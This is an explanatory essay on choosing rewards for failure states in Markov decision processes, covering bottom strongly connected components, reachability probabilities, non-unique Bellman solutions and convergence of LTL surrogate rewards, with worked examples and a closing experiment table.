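# Reward design for reaching a goal and avoiding absorbing failure in Markov decision processes

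## Markov decision processes and where a run ends up

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the next state depends partly on that action and partly on chance. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Engineers now use it to plan robot movements and verify communication protocols, and it underlies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to prefer. In many of these problems the agent has a goal to reach but can also fail permanently, as when a robot falls down the stairs. Whoever sets up the problem must then choose a reward for failure states. The question here is which reward to choose if the only aim is to maximize the chance of reaching the goal.

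There are several ways to score a run that fails to reach the goal. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a small test environment for reinforcement learning, a player crosses a grid of slippery ice and tries not to fall into a hole. The default reward is 1 for the goal, 0 for a hole and 0 for any other tile, and the user can change all three. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) considers both finite and infinite penalties for failure. Its example of a finite penalty is a traveller who may miss a concert and lose the cost of the ticket, and its example of an infinite penalty is climbers on Everest who may lose their lives. In probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems that behave randomly, *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) lists three common conventions for the reward of a run that never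 reaches the goal: zero, infinity, or the reward accumulated along the way.

Part of the disagreement is about aims. The traveller in the first example is right to take the cheap flight with the risky connection, because the expensive one costs more than the ticket is worth, but an agent that maximizes only its chance of arriving would take the expensive flight. The word "number" is also ambiguous, because it may mean the reward for entering the failure state or the value of that state once the agent is there. The definitions below distinguish the two.

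### The model and a small example

An agent begins at a start state and has the task of reaching a goal. It has three actions. The short route takes 1 step and reaches the goal with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent crashes. The long route takes 20 steps and reaches the goal with probability 0.98; otherwise the agent crashes on the last step. The agent can also wait, which leaves it at the start. The agent cannot leave the goal or the crash state once it gets there.

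Written as an MDP, the example has 22 states: the start, the goal, the crash and 19 places along the long route. In each state s the agent has a set of available actions, and for each of them the model gives transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

P(crash | start, short) = 0.1 and P(start | start, wait) = 1. On the default ice of Frozen Lake, the action "left" moves the player left, up or down with probability 1/3 each. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The long route therefore needs 19 states of its own, because a single "on the road" state would not record how far the agent had come.

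A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state:

π(a | s) = the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

A policy usually gives one action probability 1. The verification literature also calls policies strategies, schedulers or adversaries. Some policies base the choice of action on the whole history of the run, but in a finite MDP, some policy that ignores history and never randomises always achieves the highest probability of reaching a goal, as Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). In the example, the agent has a choice only at the start, so there are just three such policies to compare.

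Fixing a policy takes the choice out of the process and leaves a Markov chain, which moves by chance alone:

Pπ(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

A run of the chain is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It is infinite even when the agent crashes after one step, because the crash state repeats forever.

### Reward, return and value

A reward is a number attached to a transition, r(s, s′). The return of a run adds up its rewards:

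G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, and γ is the discount factor, a number at most 1 that shrinks each reward a little more the later it comes. With γ = 0.9 a reward on the third step counts for 0.81 of its face value. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of a run that begins there:

Vπ(s) = E[G | s₀ = s].

A return is a first reward plus a discounted remainder, and this gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its successors:

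Vπ(s) = Σ Pπ(s, s′) [r(s, s′) + γVπ(s′)], summed over the next states s′.

For the best achievable value, the agent takes the maximum over its actions:

Vmax(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, s′) + γVmax(s′)].

In planning papers, including the one by Kolobov and colleagues, the same equation often has costs instead of rewards and a minimum instead of the maximum.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of −5 on the transition into a crash and no reward after that. The value of the crash state is 0, because value includes only future rewards. A designer who says the crash "is worth −5" could mean the reward or the value, which enter the Bellman equation differently.

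### The chance of ever reaching the goal

The reachability probability of a state is the probability that a run from it ever visits the goal, however long that takes:

pπ(s) = Pr(sₜ = goal for some t | s₀ = s).

Kolobov and colleagues write the probability of reaching the goal as a sum, over all time steps, of the probability that the run first reaches the goal at that step. Every term has the same weight, so reaching the goal at step 1,000 counts as much as reaching it at step 1.

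In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) describe reachability as a reward of 1 for a run that visits the target and 0 for a run that does not. Without discounting, each run's return is therefore 1 or 0, so the expected return equals the probability of reaching the target.

The three policies of the example then compare as follows.

| Action at the start | Steps until the run settles | Probability of reaching the goal | What happens otherwise |
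|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 20 | 0.98 | Crash, 0.02 |
| Short route | 1 | 0.9 | Crash, 0.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | Stays at the start forever |

The long route is best, with about 2 crashes per hundred runs compared with about 10 on the short route. Its 19 extra steps do not affect this objective. Randomising between the routes does not help, because an agent that takes the long route with probability q and the short route otherwise reaches the goal with probability 0.9 + 0.08q, which is highest at q = 1. So if rewards make a learner prefer the short route or waiting, they represent something other than the chance of reaching the goal.

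### Where runs settle

One glance at the example shows where each run ends up. In a process with thousands of states it takes some graph theory. Draw an arrow from s to s′ whenever Pπ(s, s′) is above zero. A strongly connected component is a set of states that can all reach one another along the arrows, and that no further state could join without spoiling this. If no arrow leaves the component, it is a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC):

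Pπ(s, s′) = 0 for every s in the set and every s′ outside it.

A single state counts as a component only if it has an arrow to itself. The simplest BSCC is therefore an absorbing state, one with Pπ(s, s) = 1, such as the goal or the crash. A larger BSCC might be three rooms that a robot patrols in a circle because its policy never sends it into the corridor. All states outside the BSCCs are transient. A run may visit a transient state many times, but with probability 1 the number of visits is finite.

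*The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states the standard theorem that makes these sets useful. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain enters a BSCC and then visits every state of that BSCC infinitely often.

The first half holds because a path in a finite chain can never return to a component it has left, so from every state some path reaches a component with no exit, which is a BSCC. If the chain has n states, there is therefore some p > 0 such that a run has probability at least p of entering a BSCC within n steps, whatever state it is in. The probability that it has not entered one after kn steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. This can fail in an infinite chain. For example, a chain that counts upward forever through 1, 2, 3 and so on has no BSCC for its runs to enter.

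"With probability 1" is slightly weaker than "always". *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, shows the difference with a chain of three states. The first state always leads to the second, and from the second the run returns to the first with probability 0.7 or moves to the third with probability 0.3. A run can therefore alternate between the first two states forever. But the probability of making n round trips is 0.7ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the run reaches the third state with probability 1.

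To apply the theorem to reachability, we make the goal absorbing, as Kolobov and colleagues do, so that a run cannot pass through the goal and end up elsewhere. With probability 1, a run then ends either at the goal or in a BSCC that does not contain it, and pπ(s) is the probability that it ends at the goal. This probability is therefore 1 at the goal and 0 in every other BSCC. Only transient states can have values between 0 and 1, and these follow from the Bellman equation once we set the values in the BSCCs.

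### Failure states, failure regions and dead ends

"Failure" can refer to a designer's label, to the behaviour of one policy, or to a fact about the whole MDP, and failure in one sense can easily occur without failure in the others.

A failure state is an absorbing state that the designer has labelled as a failure, such as the crash. A failure region is a BSCC of the policy's chain that contains no goal state. The crash on its own forms a failure region under all three policies. The start also forms one under the policy of always waiting, because its only arrow leads back to itself. No designer would think to label the start a failure, and nothing that happens there looks like one, but the agent never reaches the goal.

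Kolobov and colleagues define a dead end as a state from which every policy has probability 0 of reaching the goal. The crash is a dead end, but the start is not, because some policy reaches the goal from there with probability 0.98, whatever policy the agent currently follows. The start is absorbing in the Markov chain produced by always waiting, but not in the MDP, because two other actions lead out of it. The start and the wait action together form an end component, the verification literature's term for a part of an MDP in which the agent can choose to stay forever.

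Some dead ends lie outside every failure region. Suppose the agent takes a wrong turn onto a one-way road that leads to a certain crash ten steps later. Every point on that road is a dead end, but the points before the crash are transient. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) defines dead ends for a single policy, calling a state a "dead-end for π" if π reaches the terminal state from it with probability 0. This definition includes the failure regions of π and the transient states from which π can only end up in those regions.

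An example in the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues shows that labelling a state "fail" does not make it a dead end. An agent sets out on a task and chooses between two procedures. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the agent to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise puts the agent in the "fail" state, where it can stop for good or reset to the start. The agent can also wait at the start. If its policy is to wait at the start and stop in the "fail" state, the probability of eventually succeeding is 0 from both states. If its policy is to set out, always use the safe procedure and reset from "fail", that probability is 1 from both, so neither state is a dead end.

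Another version of the tutorial's model differs only in removing the reset action and giving the safe procedure a 0.1 chance of failing. The "fail" state keeps its label but is now a dead end, and the best probability from the start drops to 0.75.

A designer who knows the model can list the dead ends once, because they depend only on the MDP. Failure regions also depend on the policy, so their list can change whenever the agent changes its behaviour, as it does repeatedly during learning.

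The change can also be abrupt. Suppose a policy waits at the start with probability w on each step and otherwise sets off on the long route. For any w below 1, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1, and its chance of reaching the goal is the full 0.98, even at w = 0.99, where it waits 99 steps on average. At w = 1, no arrow leads out of the start, so the start changes from a transient state into a failure region and the probability of reaching the goal falls to 0. The difference is easy to miss in short trials. Gymnasium cuts off an episode of the small Frozen Lake map after 100 steps. Under the same limit here, the agent with w = 0.99 would still be at the start in about 37% of episodes, and those episodes would look the same as those of an agent that never leaves.

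## Calculating state values from the structure of the chain

For a fixed policy, the graph of the Markov chain and a set of linear equations determine the value of every state. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the strongly connected components of the chain.
2. Mark the components that no arrow leaves. These are the BSCCs.
3. Assign a value to each state inside a BSCC.
4. Solve for the values of the transient states.

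In the example of the long and short routes, the agent never returns to a place it has left, so the probabilities follow directly from the description. When there are loops among the transient states, calculating the probabilities requires some algebra. The following chain has a loop between its two transient states, a and b.

| From | To a | To b | To the goal | To the failure region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
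| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The goal is absorbing. The failure region consists of two states, f₁ and f₂, which alternate forever, and runs enter it at f₁.

### Finding the components

Replacing a 0.2 in the table with 0.001 would change how often runs fail, but not where they can end up. The first two steps therefore use only graph search.

The standard method comes from *Depth-First Search and Linear Graph Algorithms* (Tarjan, 1972). A depth-first search follows arrows from state to state, always continuing from the newest state it has reached, and backs up when that state has no untried arrows left. It numbers the states in the order it first visits them. *Finding Strong Components Using Depth-First Search* (Tarjan and Zwick, 2022) calls the first state visited in each component its leader. A state is a leader if the search, when about to back out of it, has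 found no path from it to an earlier state in an unfinished component. The leader's component consists of the leader and all states visited after it that have not yet been assigned to a component.

The search starts at a, which it numbers 1, and moves to b, which it numbers 2. One arrow from b leads back to a, so b is not a leader. Another leads to the goal (number 3), whose only arrow returns to itself, so the goal is its own component. The last arrow from b leads to f₁ (number 4), which leads to f₂ (number 5). An arrow from f₂ leads back to f₁, so {f₁, f₂} is a component. The search then backs up to a and closes the component {a, b}.

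The components {goal} and {f₁, f₂} are BSCCs because no arrow leaves them, but {a, b} is not, because the arrow from a to the goal leaves it. Graph algorithms usually also count a single state without an arrow to itself as a component. Such a state is never a BSCC, because every state of a Markov chain has at least one outgoing arrow, which in this case must lead to another state.

Tarjan bounds the running time by k₁V + k₂E + k₃ for a graph with V states and E arrows, where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are constants. The time is linear because the search follows each arrow only once. A graph with a million states and five arrows from each takes some multiple of six million operations. Running a separate search from every state could take up to a million times as long.

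### The equations for the transient states

Let x(s) be the unknown value of a transient state s, without discounting and with no rewards along the way. The next state is either another transient state, whose value is also unknown, or a state u in a BSCC, whose value v(u) comes from step 3. The Bellman equation therefore splits into two sums:

x(s) = Σ P(s, t) x(t) + Σ P(s, u) v(u), with t ranging over the transient states and u over the states in BSCCs.

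Let the matrix Q hold the probabilities of moving between transient states, and let the vector b hold the second sum, one number for each transient state. With I for the identity matrix, the equations become

x = Qx + b, so (I − Q)x = b, and x = (I − Q)⁻¹b.

If the agent does collect rewards along the way, b(s) also includes the expected reward on the next step from s.

For the probability of success, the goal has value 1 and the failure region has value 0:

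x(a) = 0.5x(b) + 0.3

x(b) = 0.4x(a) + 0.4

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(a) = 0.2x(a) + 0.5. Hence x(a) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and x(b) = 0.65.

The probability of failure can be calculated by changing only the vector b. With value 1 in the failure region and 0 at the goal, both entries of b are 0.2, and the solutions are 0.375 from state a and 0.35 from state b. Each adds up to 1 with the success probability from the same state, because a run ends in some BSCC with probability 1. For the expected number of steps before the run enters a BSCC, both entries of the vector are 1, since every step from a transient state adds 1 to the count. This gives 1.875 steps from state a and 1.75 from state b.

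All three calculations use the fundamental matrix, N = (I − Q)⁻¹. Its entries are expected numbers of visits, counting the visit at the start.

| Starting state | Expected visits to a | Expected visits to b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| b | 0.5 | 1.25 |

A run from a returns to a with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the expected number of visits to a is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25. Each visit to a is followed by a visit to b with probability 0.5, so the expected number of visits to b is 0.625. The chain moves to the goal with probability 0.3 from a and 0.4 from b, so the probability of success from a is 1.25 × 0.3 + 0.625 × 0.4, which is again 0.625.

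The Statistics LibreTexts chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that I − Q always has an inverse. The entries of Qⁿ are the probabilities that a run is in a given transient state after n steps. Runs eventually leave the transient states for good with probability 1, so these entries shrink to zero as n grows. Suppose (I − Q)x = 0 for some vector x. Then x = Qx, and so x = Qⁿx for every n. The right-hand side tends to zero as n grows, so x must be zero. A square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero has an inverse.

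The lecture chapter *Absorption and Reward* derives the formula for N by adding up the expected visits at each time step, which gives N = I + Q + Q² + …. Multiplying this sum by Q removes the first term, so QN = N − I, which rearranges to (I − Q)N = I.

The proof fails if Q includes a BSCC. Adding f₁ and f₂ to the unknowns would produce the equations x(f₁) = x(f₂) and x(f₂) = x(f₁), which any number satisfies, so I − Q would have no inverse and the solution would not be unique.

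### Larger chains

Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* that inverting I − Q to get the full matrix N is infeasible for large models, because N has an entry for every pair of transient states. For a chain with millions of states, we can instead solve the equations for only the vector b that we need.

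The components from step 1 also reduce the work of calculating state values. Tarjan and Zwick's ordering theorem implies that the depth-first search finishes a component only after it has finished every other component reachable from it. A solver can therefore process the components in the order the search finishes them, with the values each one needs from outside already known. Gaussian elimination on n unknowns takes on the order of n³ operations, so solving 1,000 states as a single system takes about 10⁹ operations, while solving them as 100 components of ten states each takes about 10⁵ in total.

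The system x = Qx + b gives the probability of one outcome from every starting state. To find the probabilities of many outcomes from a single start, it is cheaper to solve for the expected visits y:

y(s) = Pr(s₀ = s) + Σ y(t) P(t, s), summed over the transient states t.

Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with a program that simulates a six-sided die by flipping coins. The usual method solves six systems of equations, one for each face. Solving a single system for the expected number of visits to each state gives 1/3 for three of the states. Each of these three states leads to two of the faces with probability 1/2 each, so every face has probability 1/6.

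Solvers often use iteration instead of elimination. They start from x = 0 and repeatedly replace x with Qx + b. In the worked chain, the estimates for state a are 0.3, 0.5, 0.56 and so on, rising towards 0.625. Mertens and colleagues report that the model checkers Storm, PRISM and mcsta all implement a rule that stops once two successive estimates are close, but this rule can leave a large error. For example, a state that stays put with probability 0.999999 and otherwise moves to the goal or a failure state with equal probability has a true success probability of 0.5. The first iteration raises its estimate from 0 to 0.0000005, and a solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 stops there. Sound methods compute a lower and an upper bound and stop only when the two are close.

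### Reward inside a BSCC

When a designer has written a reward function, the value that step 3 assigns to a BSCC depends on the rewards inside that BSCC and on how the return combines them.

With a discount factor γ below 1, a constant reward r on every step is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

A reward of −1 per step therefore has a total value of −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999. A designer who thinks of −1 as a mild penalty may not notice how large the total is. If the agent in the worked chain also receives 1 on entering the goal, the value of a at γ = 0.99 is about −36.2. Without the per-step reward inside the failure region, it would be about 0.62.

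Discounted values can also differ between states of the same BSCC. If the step from f₁ to f₂ has reward −2 and the step back has reward 0, the Bellman equations give about −100.5 at f₁ and −99.5 at f₂, because a run that starts at f₁ receives each −2 one step sooner.

Without discounting, a reward of −1 per step adds up to minus infinity. The general reason, stated by Mertens and colleagues, is that the expected number of visits is finite for every transient state and infinite for every state in a BSCC that the run can reach. Infinite values also make it impossible to compare states by risk, because a state with a 0.375 chance of entering the failure region and one with a 0.001 chance would both be worth minus infinity.

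The total reward still fails to converge if nonzero rewards cancel out. If f₁ gives a reward of 1 and f₂ gives −1, for example, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. With probability 1, a run that enters a BSCC crosses every arrow inside it infinitely often, so its total converges only if all the rewards in the BSCC are zero.

The average-reward criterion avoids infinite sums by defining the value of a run as the limit of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (Meggendorfer, 2023) sets out the classical result that every state of a BSCC has the same average reward. This is because the long-run fraction of time a run spends in each state does not depend on where it entered. The value of the BSCC is the average of its rewards, weighted by those fractions. A run in the failure region alternates between f₁ and f₂ forever, but the fraction of time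 it spends in each converges to one half, so a reward of −2 on every other step gives both states a value of −1.

The average reward from a transient state is the average of the BSCCs' average rewards, weighted by the state's absorption probabilities. If the goal gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the failure region gives 0, the average reward is 0.625 from a and 0.65 from b, which are the probabilities of success. Rewards on the steps between a and b don't affect these averages, because their total is finite and tends to zero when divided by the number of steps n as n grows.

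### What the transient states contribute

Hartmanns and Modderman study path abstraction, which removes the transient part of a chain without changing the results by replacing all the paths through a set of states with direct transitions. Applied to {a, b} for runs that start at a, it leaves a transition to the goal with probability 0.625 and a transition to the failure region with probability 0.375. If every step carried a reward of 1, each new transition would carry the average reward of the paths it replaces, about 1.9 for the goal and 1.83 for failure. The average of these rewards, weighted by the transition probabilities, is the 1.875 expected steps. Hartmanns and Modderman prove that removing the states in stages, each time over a larger set that contains the last, gives the same result as removing them all at once.

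So without discounting, and with no rewards along the way, the transient states affect the value only through the probabilities of ending in each BSCC:

V(s) = Σ Pr(run from s ends in C) · w(C), summed over the BSCCs C.

Here w(C) is the reward on entering C plus the value of staying there. The formula assumes that this sum does not depend on where the run enters C, so that each BSCC has a single value w(C).

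The textbook's drunkard's walk shows how much the values of the transient states depend on these numbers. A man starts at one of three corners between his home and a bar and moves one block left or right with equal probability until he reaches either end. From the three corners, in order from home, his chance of ending up at the bar is 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the bar is worth 1 and home is worth 0, these probabilities are the values of the corners. Swapping the values of the bar and home changes the corner values to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the best corner becomes the worst even though the transition probabilities are the same.

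Designing a reward for a process with permanent outcomes therefore largely means deciding what value to give each BSCC. Suppose the goal has value g and every failure region has the same smaller value f. A policy that succeeds with probability p then has value f + (g − f)p, which rises with p, so the reward ranks policies by their chance of success regardless of the exact values of g and f. This ranking can fail when failure regions have different values. For example, if the goal has value 1, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in a region with value −10 has value −2.3. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a region with value 0 has value 0.5, so a learner would prefer it despite its lower chance of success.

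## Why failure regions must be held at zero

The success probabilities in the worked chain depended on clamping the failure region at 0, which means fixing its value before solving for anything else. This is necessary because, without discounting, any number satisfies the Bellman equation inside the region, and each choice gives different values for a and b.

### The Bellman equation inside a failure region

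Without rewards or discounting, the Bellman equation for a state other than the goal is

V(s) = Σ Pπ(s, s′) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

Each state's value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. In a failure region, every successor is also in the region. If every state there has the same value c, the average is also c, so the equation holds for any c. The goal's value of 1 does not affect this, because the goal cannot be reached from the region.

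All states in the region must have the same value. Let M be the highest value in the region. The successors of a state with value M have values that average to M, and none exceeds M, so they all equal M. The same applies to their successors, and since every state of a BSCC can reach every other, the whole region has value M. For example, if a robot patrols three rooms forever, all three rooms could have the value 0, 0.4 or 17, but they could not have different values.

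*Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) traces a difficulty in reinforcement learning to this freedom. A learner that updates each state's value from its current estimates of the next states' values can settle on any of these constants.

Any discounting removes this freedom, because the equation for a constant becomes c = γc, and for γ below 1 its only solution is c = 0. But discounting also changes the objective, so a designer who wants the exact probability of success needs another way to fix the constant.

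### The whole family of solutions

Suppose the policy's chain has failure regions C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₖ. Any solution gives each region Cᵢ some constant cᵢ. Once we fix these constants, the equations for the transient states have exactly one solution, because I − Q has an inverse. It is the weighted sum over BSCCs from the previous section, with value 1 for the goal and cᵢ for each region Cᵢ:

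V(s) = pπ(s) + Σ cᵢ Pr(run from s ends in Cᵢ).

This formula gives every solution of the Bellman equation, with one free number for each failure region. If a chain has no failure regions, the only solution gives every state the value 1.

The worked chain has one failure region. A run starting from a enters it with probability 0.375, and a run starting from b enters it with probability 0.35, so the solutions are V(a) = 0.625 + 0.375c and V(b) = 0.65 + 0.35c.

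| Value c of the failure region | V(a) | V(b) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 1.35 |

All four rows satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, but only the row with c = 0 contains the reachability probabilities. The row with c = 1 looks plausible because all its numbers could be probabilities, but it wrongly implies that every run reaches the goal.

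### The least non-negative solution

Textbooks on Markov chains usually single out the right solution without mentioning BSCCs. *Classification of chains and states*, a set of lecture notes, gives the standard theorem: the notes characterise the reachability probabilities as the smallest non-negative solution of the equations. The lecture chapter *Chapter 3. Hitting times and Hitting Probabilities* proves it by applying the Bellman equation n times in a row, which gives

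V(s) = Pr(the run reaches the goal within n steps) + E[V(sₙ), counted only if the run has not reached the goal by step n].

With c = 2, for example, V(a) is 1.375. After one step, this splits into 0.3 for runs that have reached the goal and 1.075 for the rest. After two steps, the split is 0.5 and 0.875, and as n grows, it tends to 0.625 and 0.75. The limit 0.625 is the probability of success, and 0.75 is the value that the solution assigns to runs that never succeed, 2 × 0.375.

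If V is non-negative, so is the second part, and V(s) is at least the probability of reaching the goal within n steps, for every n. Therefore V(s) is at least pπ(s). Since pπ is itself a non-negative solution, it is the least non-negative solution. The restriction to non-negative solutions is necessary, because c = −1 gives V(a) = 0.25, which is below the true probability.

According to the lecture chapter, pπ is also the only non-negative solution for which the second part tends to zero from every state. In a finite chain, this condition is equivalent to setting every cᵢ to zero. The theorem also covers infinite chains, where there may be no region to hold at zero. For example, a chain that counts upward forever without reaching the goal has the equations V(1) = V(2) = V(3) and so on. Any constant satisfies them, and the least non-negative solution is again 0.

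The theorem explains why iteration from x = 0 works. If we keep the goal at 1 and start every other state at 0, the estimate after k updates is the probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The estimates 0.3, 0.5 and 0.56 for state a in the previous section are the probabilities of reaching it within one, two and three steps. They rise towards the least solution and cannot exceed it.

Other starting values can give different results. Suppose we start f₁ at 0.8 and f₂ at 0.2. If we update both at once, they swap values at every update and never converge. If we update them one at a time, the estimate for a depends on which we update first. Starting with f₁, both become 0.2 and the estimate is 0.7. Starting with f₂, both become 0.8 and the estimate is 0.925.

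### What a wrong constant does to preferences

A wrong constant matters most if it changes which policy a learner prefers. In the example of the long and short routes, let the crash state have value c. The long route then has value 0.98 + 0.02c and the short route 0.9 + 0.1c.

| Value c of the crash | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
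| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.1 |

The long route's value is 0.08(1 − c) higher than the short route's, so the long route is better for every c below 1, including the negative values used as failure penalties. When c is above 1, the short route is better because crashing is worth more than reaching the goal and the short route crashes more often.

One reason to set the constant to zero, and not just below 1, is that a constant close to 1 shrinks the difference between policies. At c = 0.9 the long route leads by only 0.008, a tenth of the true difference, so a learner whose estimates are off by 0.01 could easily pick the short route.

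The more serious difficulty is that the Bellman equation allows different failure regions to have different constants. Suppose there are two other routes. The first reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in a ditch. The second reaches it with probability 0.69 and otherwise ends on a roundabout that the agent circles forever. If the ditch has value 0.01 and the roundabout 0.05, the first route has value 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703 and the second 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.7055. The second route has the higher value even though it is less likely to reach the goal and both constants are small.

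The damage is limited if all the constants lie between 0 and ε, because a policy's value then exceeds its success probability p by at most ε(1 − p). The policy can overtake a better one only if its success probability is lower by less than that amount. With ε = 0.05, the roundabout route could overtake routes whose success probability is higher by up to about 0.0155, but not one with a success probability of 0.75.

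Waiting gets the largest boost because an agent that always waits is in a failure region from the first step, so the value of waiting is the constant itself. On a hard task where the best policy succeeds only 3% of the time, a leftover constant of 0.05 at the start makes waiting forever look better than that policy.

### A reward for visiting states again and again

Some tasks never end. A patrol robot, for example, may have to keep returning to its charging station for as long as it runs. We describe such a task by marking some of the states and counting a run as a success if it visits marked states infinitely often. Engineers often write these tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for specifying the order and repetition of events, and a standard construction translates the formulas into marked states.

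By the theorem about BSCCs, with probability 1 a run succeeds exactly when the BSCC it ends up in contains a marked state. A BSCC is called accepting if it contains a marked state and rejecting otherwise. A rejecting BSCC is a failure region, with marked states playing the role of the goal.

Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, study a widely used reward for these tasks. It has two discount factors, β and γ. At a marked state, the agent receives 1 − β, where β is slightly below 1, and everything that follows is discounted by β. At any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ. Several papers from 2021 to 2023 allowed γ to be 1, which means no discounting at unmarked states.

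With γ = 1, a run that visits marked states forever has the return

(1 − β) + β(1 − β) + β²(1 − β) + … = 1.

A run that visits marked states only m times has return 1 − βᵐ. With β = 0.99 and ten visits, the return is about 0.096, and it tends to 0 as β approaches 1. The expected return therefore approaches the probability of success. Setting γ to 1 is attractive because the return then does not depend on the number of steps between visits.

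The Bellman equation now has two cases:

V(s) = 1 − β + β Σ Pπ(s, s′) V(s′) if s is marked,

V(s) = Σ Pπ(s, s′) V(s′) if s is unmarked.

An absorbing marked state has the equation V = 1 − β + βV, whose only solution is 1, so this reward fixes the value of success without clamping. An absorbing unmarked state has the equation V = V, which every value satisfies.

Xuan and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start state, one action always succeeds by leading to an absorbing marked state, and the other always fails by leading to an absorbing unmarked state. The marked state has value 1, but the unmarked state can have any value c. If c = 2, the agent chooses the action that always fails.

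Their theorem establishes that the expected return is the unique solution of the Bellman equation if γ is below 1, or if γ equals 1 and the solution is required to be 0 at every state of every rejecting BSCC. This requirement doesn't follow from the equation, so whoever solves the equation has to impose it.

When γ is below 1, the Bellman equation has only one solution. If D is the largest difference between two solutions at any state, then D is at most the larger discount factor times D, because both solutions satisfy the equation. That factor is below 1, so D must be 0.

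When γ equals 1, the proof treats the marked states, where discounting occurs, separately from the rest. After leaving a marked state, a run with probability 1 either visits a marked state again or enters a rejecting BSCC, where the value is 0. There is no reward or discounting in between. The value of a marked state is therefore 1 − β plus β times the expected value at the next marked state, counting 0 if there isn't one. These equations involve only the marked states, and each has a discount of β, so their solution is unique. The value of any other state is the expected value at the first marked state that a run from there visits, again counting 0 if there isn't one.

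### Starting from zero

Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that, for a fixed policy, the updates converge to the unique solution if every value starts at 0. Values in a rejecting BSCC then stay at 0, because each update replaces each one with an average of zeros. The condition from the uniqueness theorem therefore holds at every update without anyone having to identify the rejecting BSCCs.

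The rest of the proof concerns the other states. With γ below 1, every update reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 1, an update at an unmarked state only averages the errors of its successors, so the largest error may not shrink at all. But from every unmarked state outside the rejecting BSCCs, some path leads either to a marked state, where β shrinks the error, or into a rejecting BSCC, where the error is already 0. Several updates together therefore shrink the largest error.

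Their example has three states, u, v and w. The marked state u leads to v, v leads back to u, and w leads to v. All three have true value 1, so the errors start at 1. With β = 0.99, the errors change as follows.

| Update | Error at u | Error at v | Error at w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The improvement starts at u, reaches v one update later and w one update after that, so the largest error takes three updates to fall from 1 to 0.99. After that, it falls by the same factor every two updates.

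For a general chain, let n be the number of unmarked states outside the rejecting BSCCs and let ε be the smallest positive transition probability. Xuan and Wang show that every n + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most 1 − (1 − β)εⁿ. This proves convergence but does not give a useful estimate of how long it takes. With 20 such states, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.99, the guaranteed reduction in the largest error over 21 updates is one part in 10²². The bound covers the worst case, where the only way out is a path through all 20 states with the smallest probability at each step, which is rare in real chains.

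### An experiment with 1,040 states

In later work, the same four researchers who proved the uniqueness theorem tested its condition on a larger chain. They started with an MDP of 20 states and a complicated LTL task, whose translation produced 1,040 states, 53 of them marked. They then fixed a policy they had obtained by reinforcement learning. In the resulting chain, Tarjan's algorithm found two accepting BSCCs with 125 states in total and one rejecting BSCC with 4 states. Knowing the BSCCs, the researchers could calculate the true probability of success from every state and check the values from the Bellman equation against it.

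Each run used γ = 1, started every value at 0 and lasted six million updates. The values settled in every case, but how close they came to the success probabilities depended on β.

| 1 − β | Error at the worst state |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4456 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0740 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0079 |

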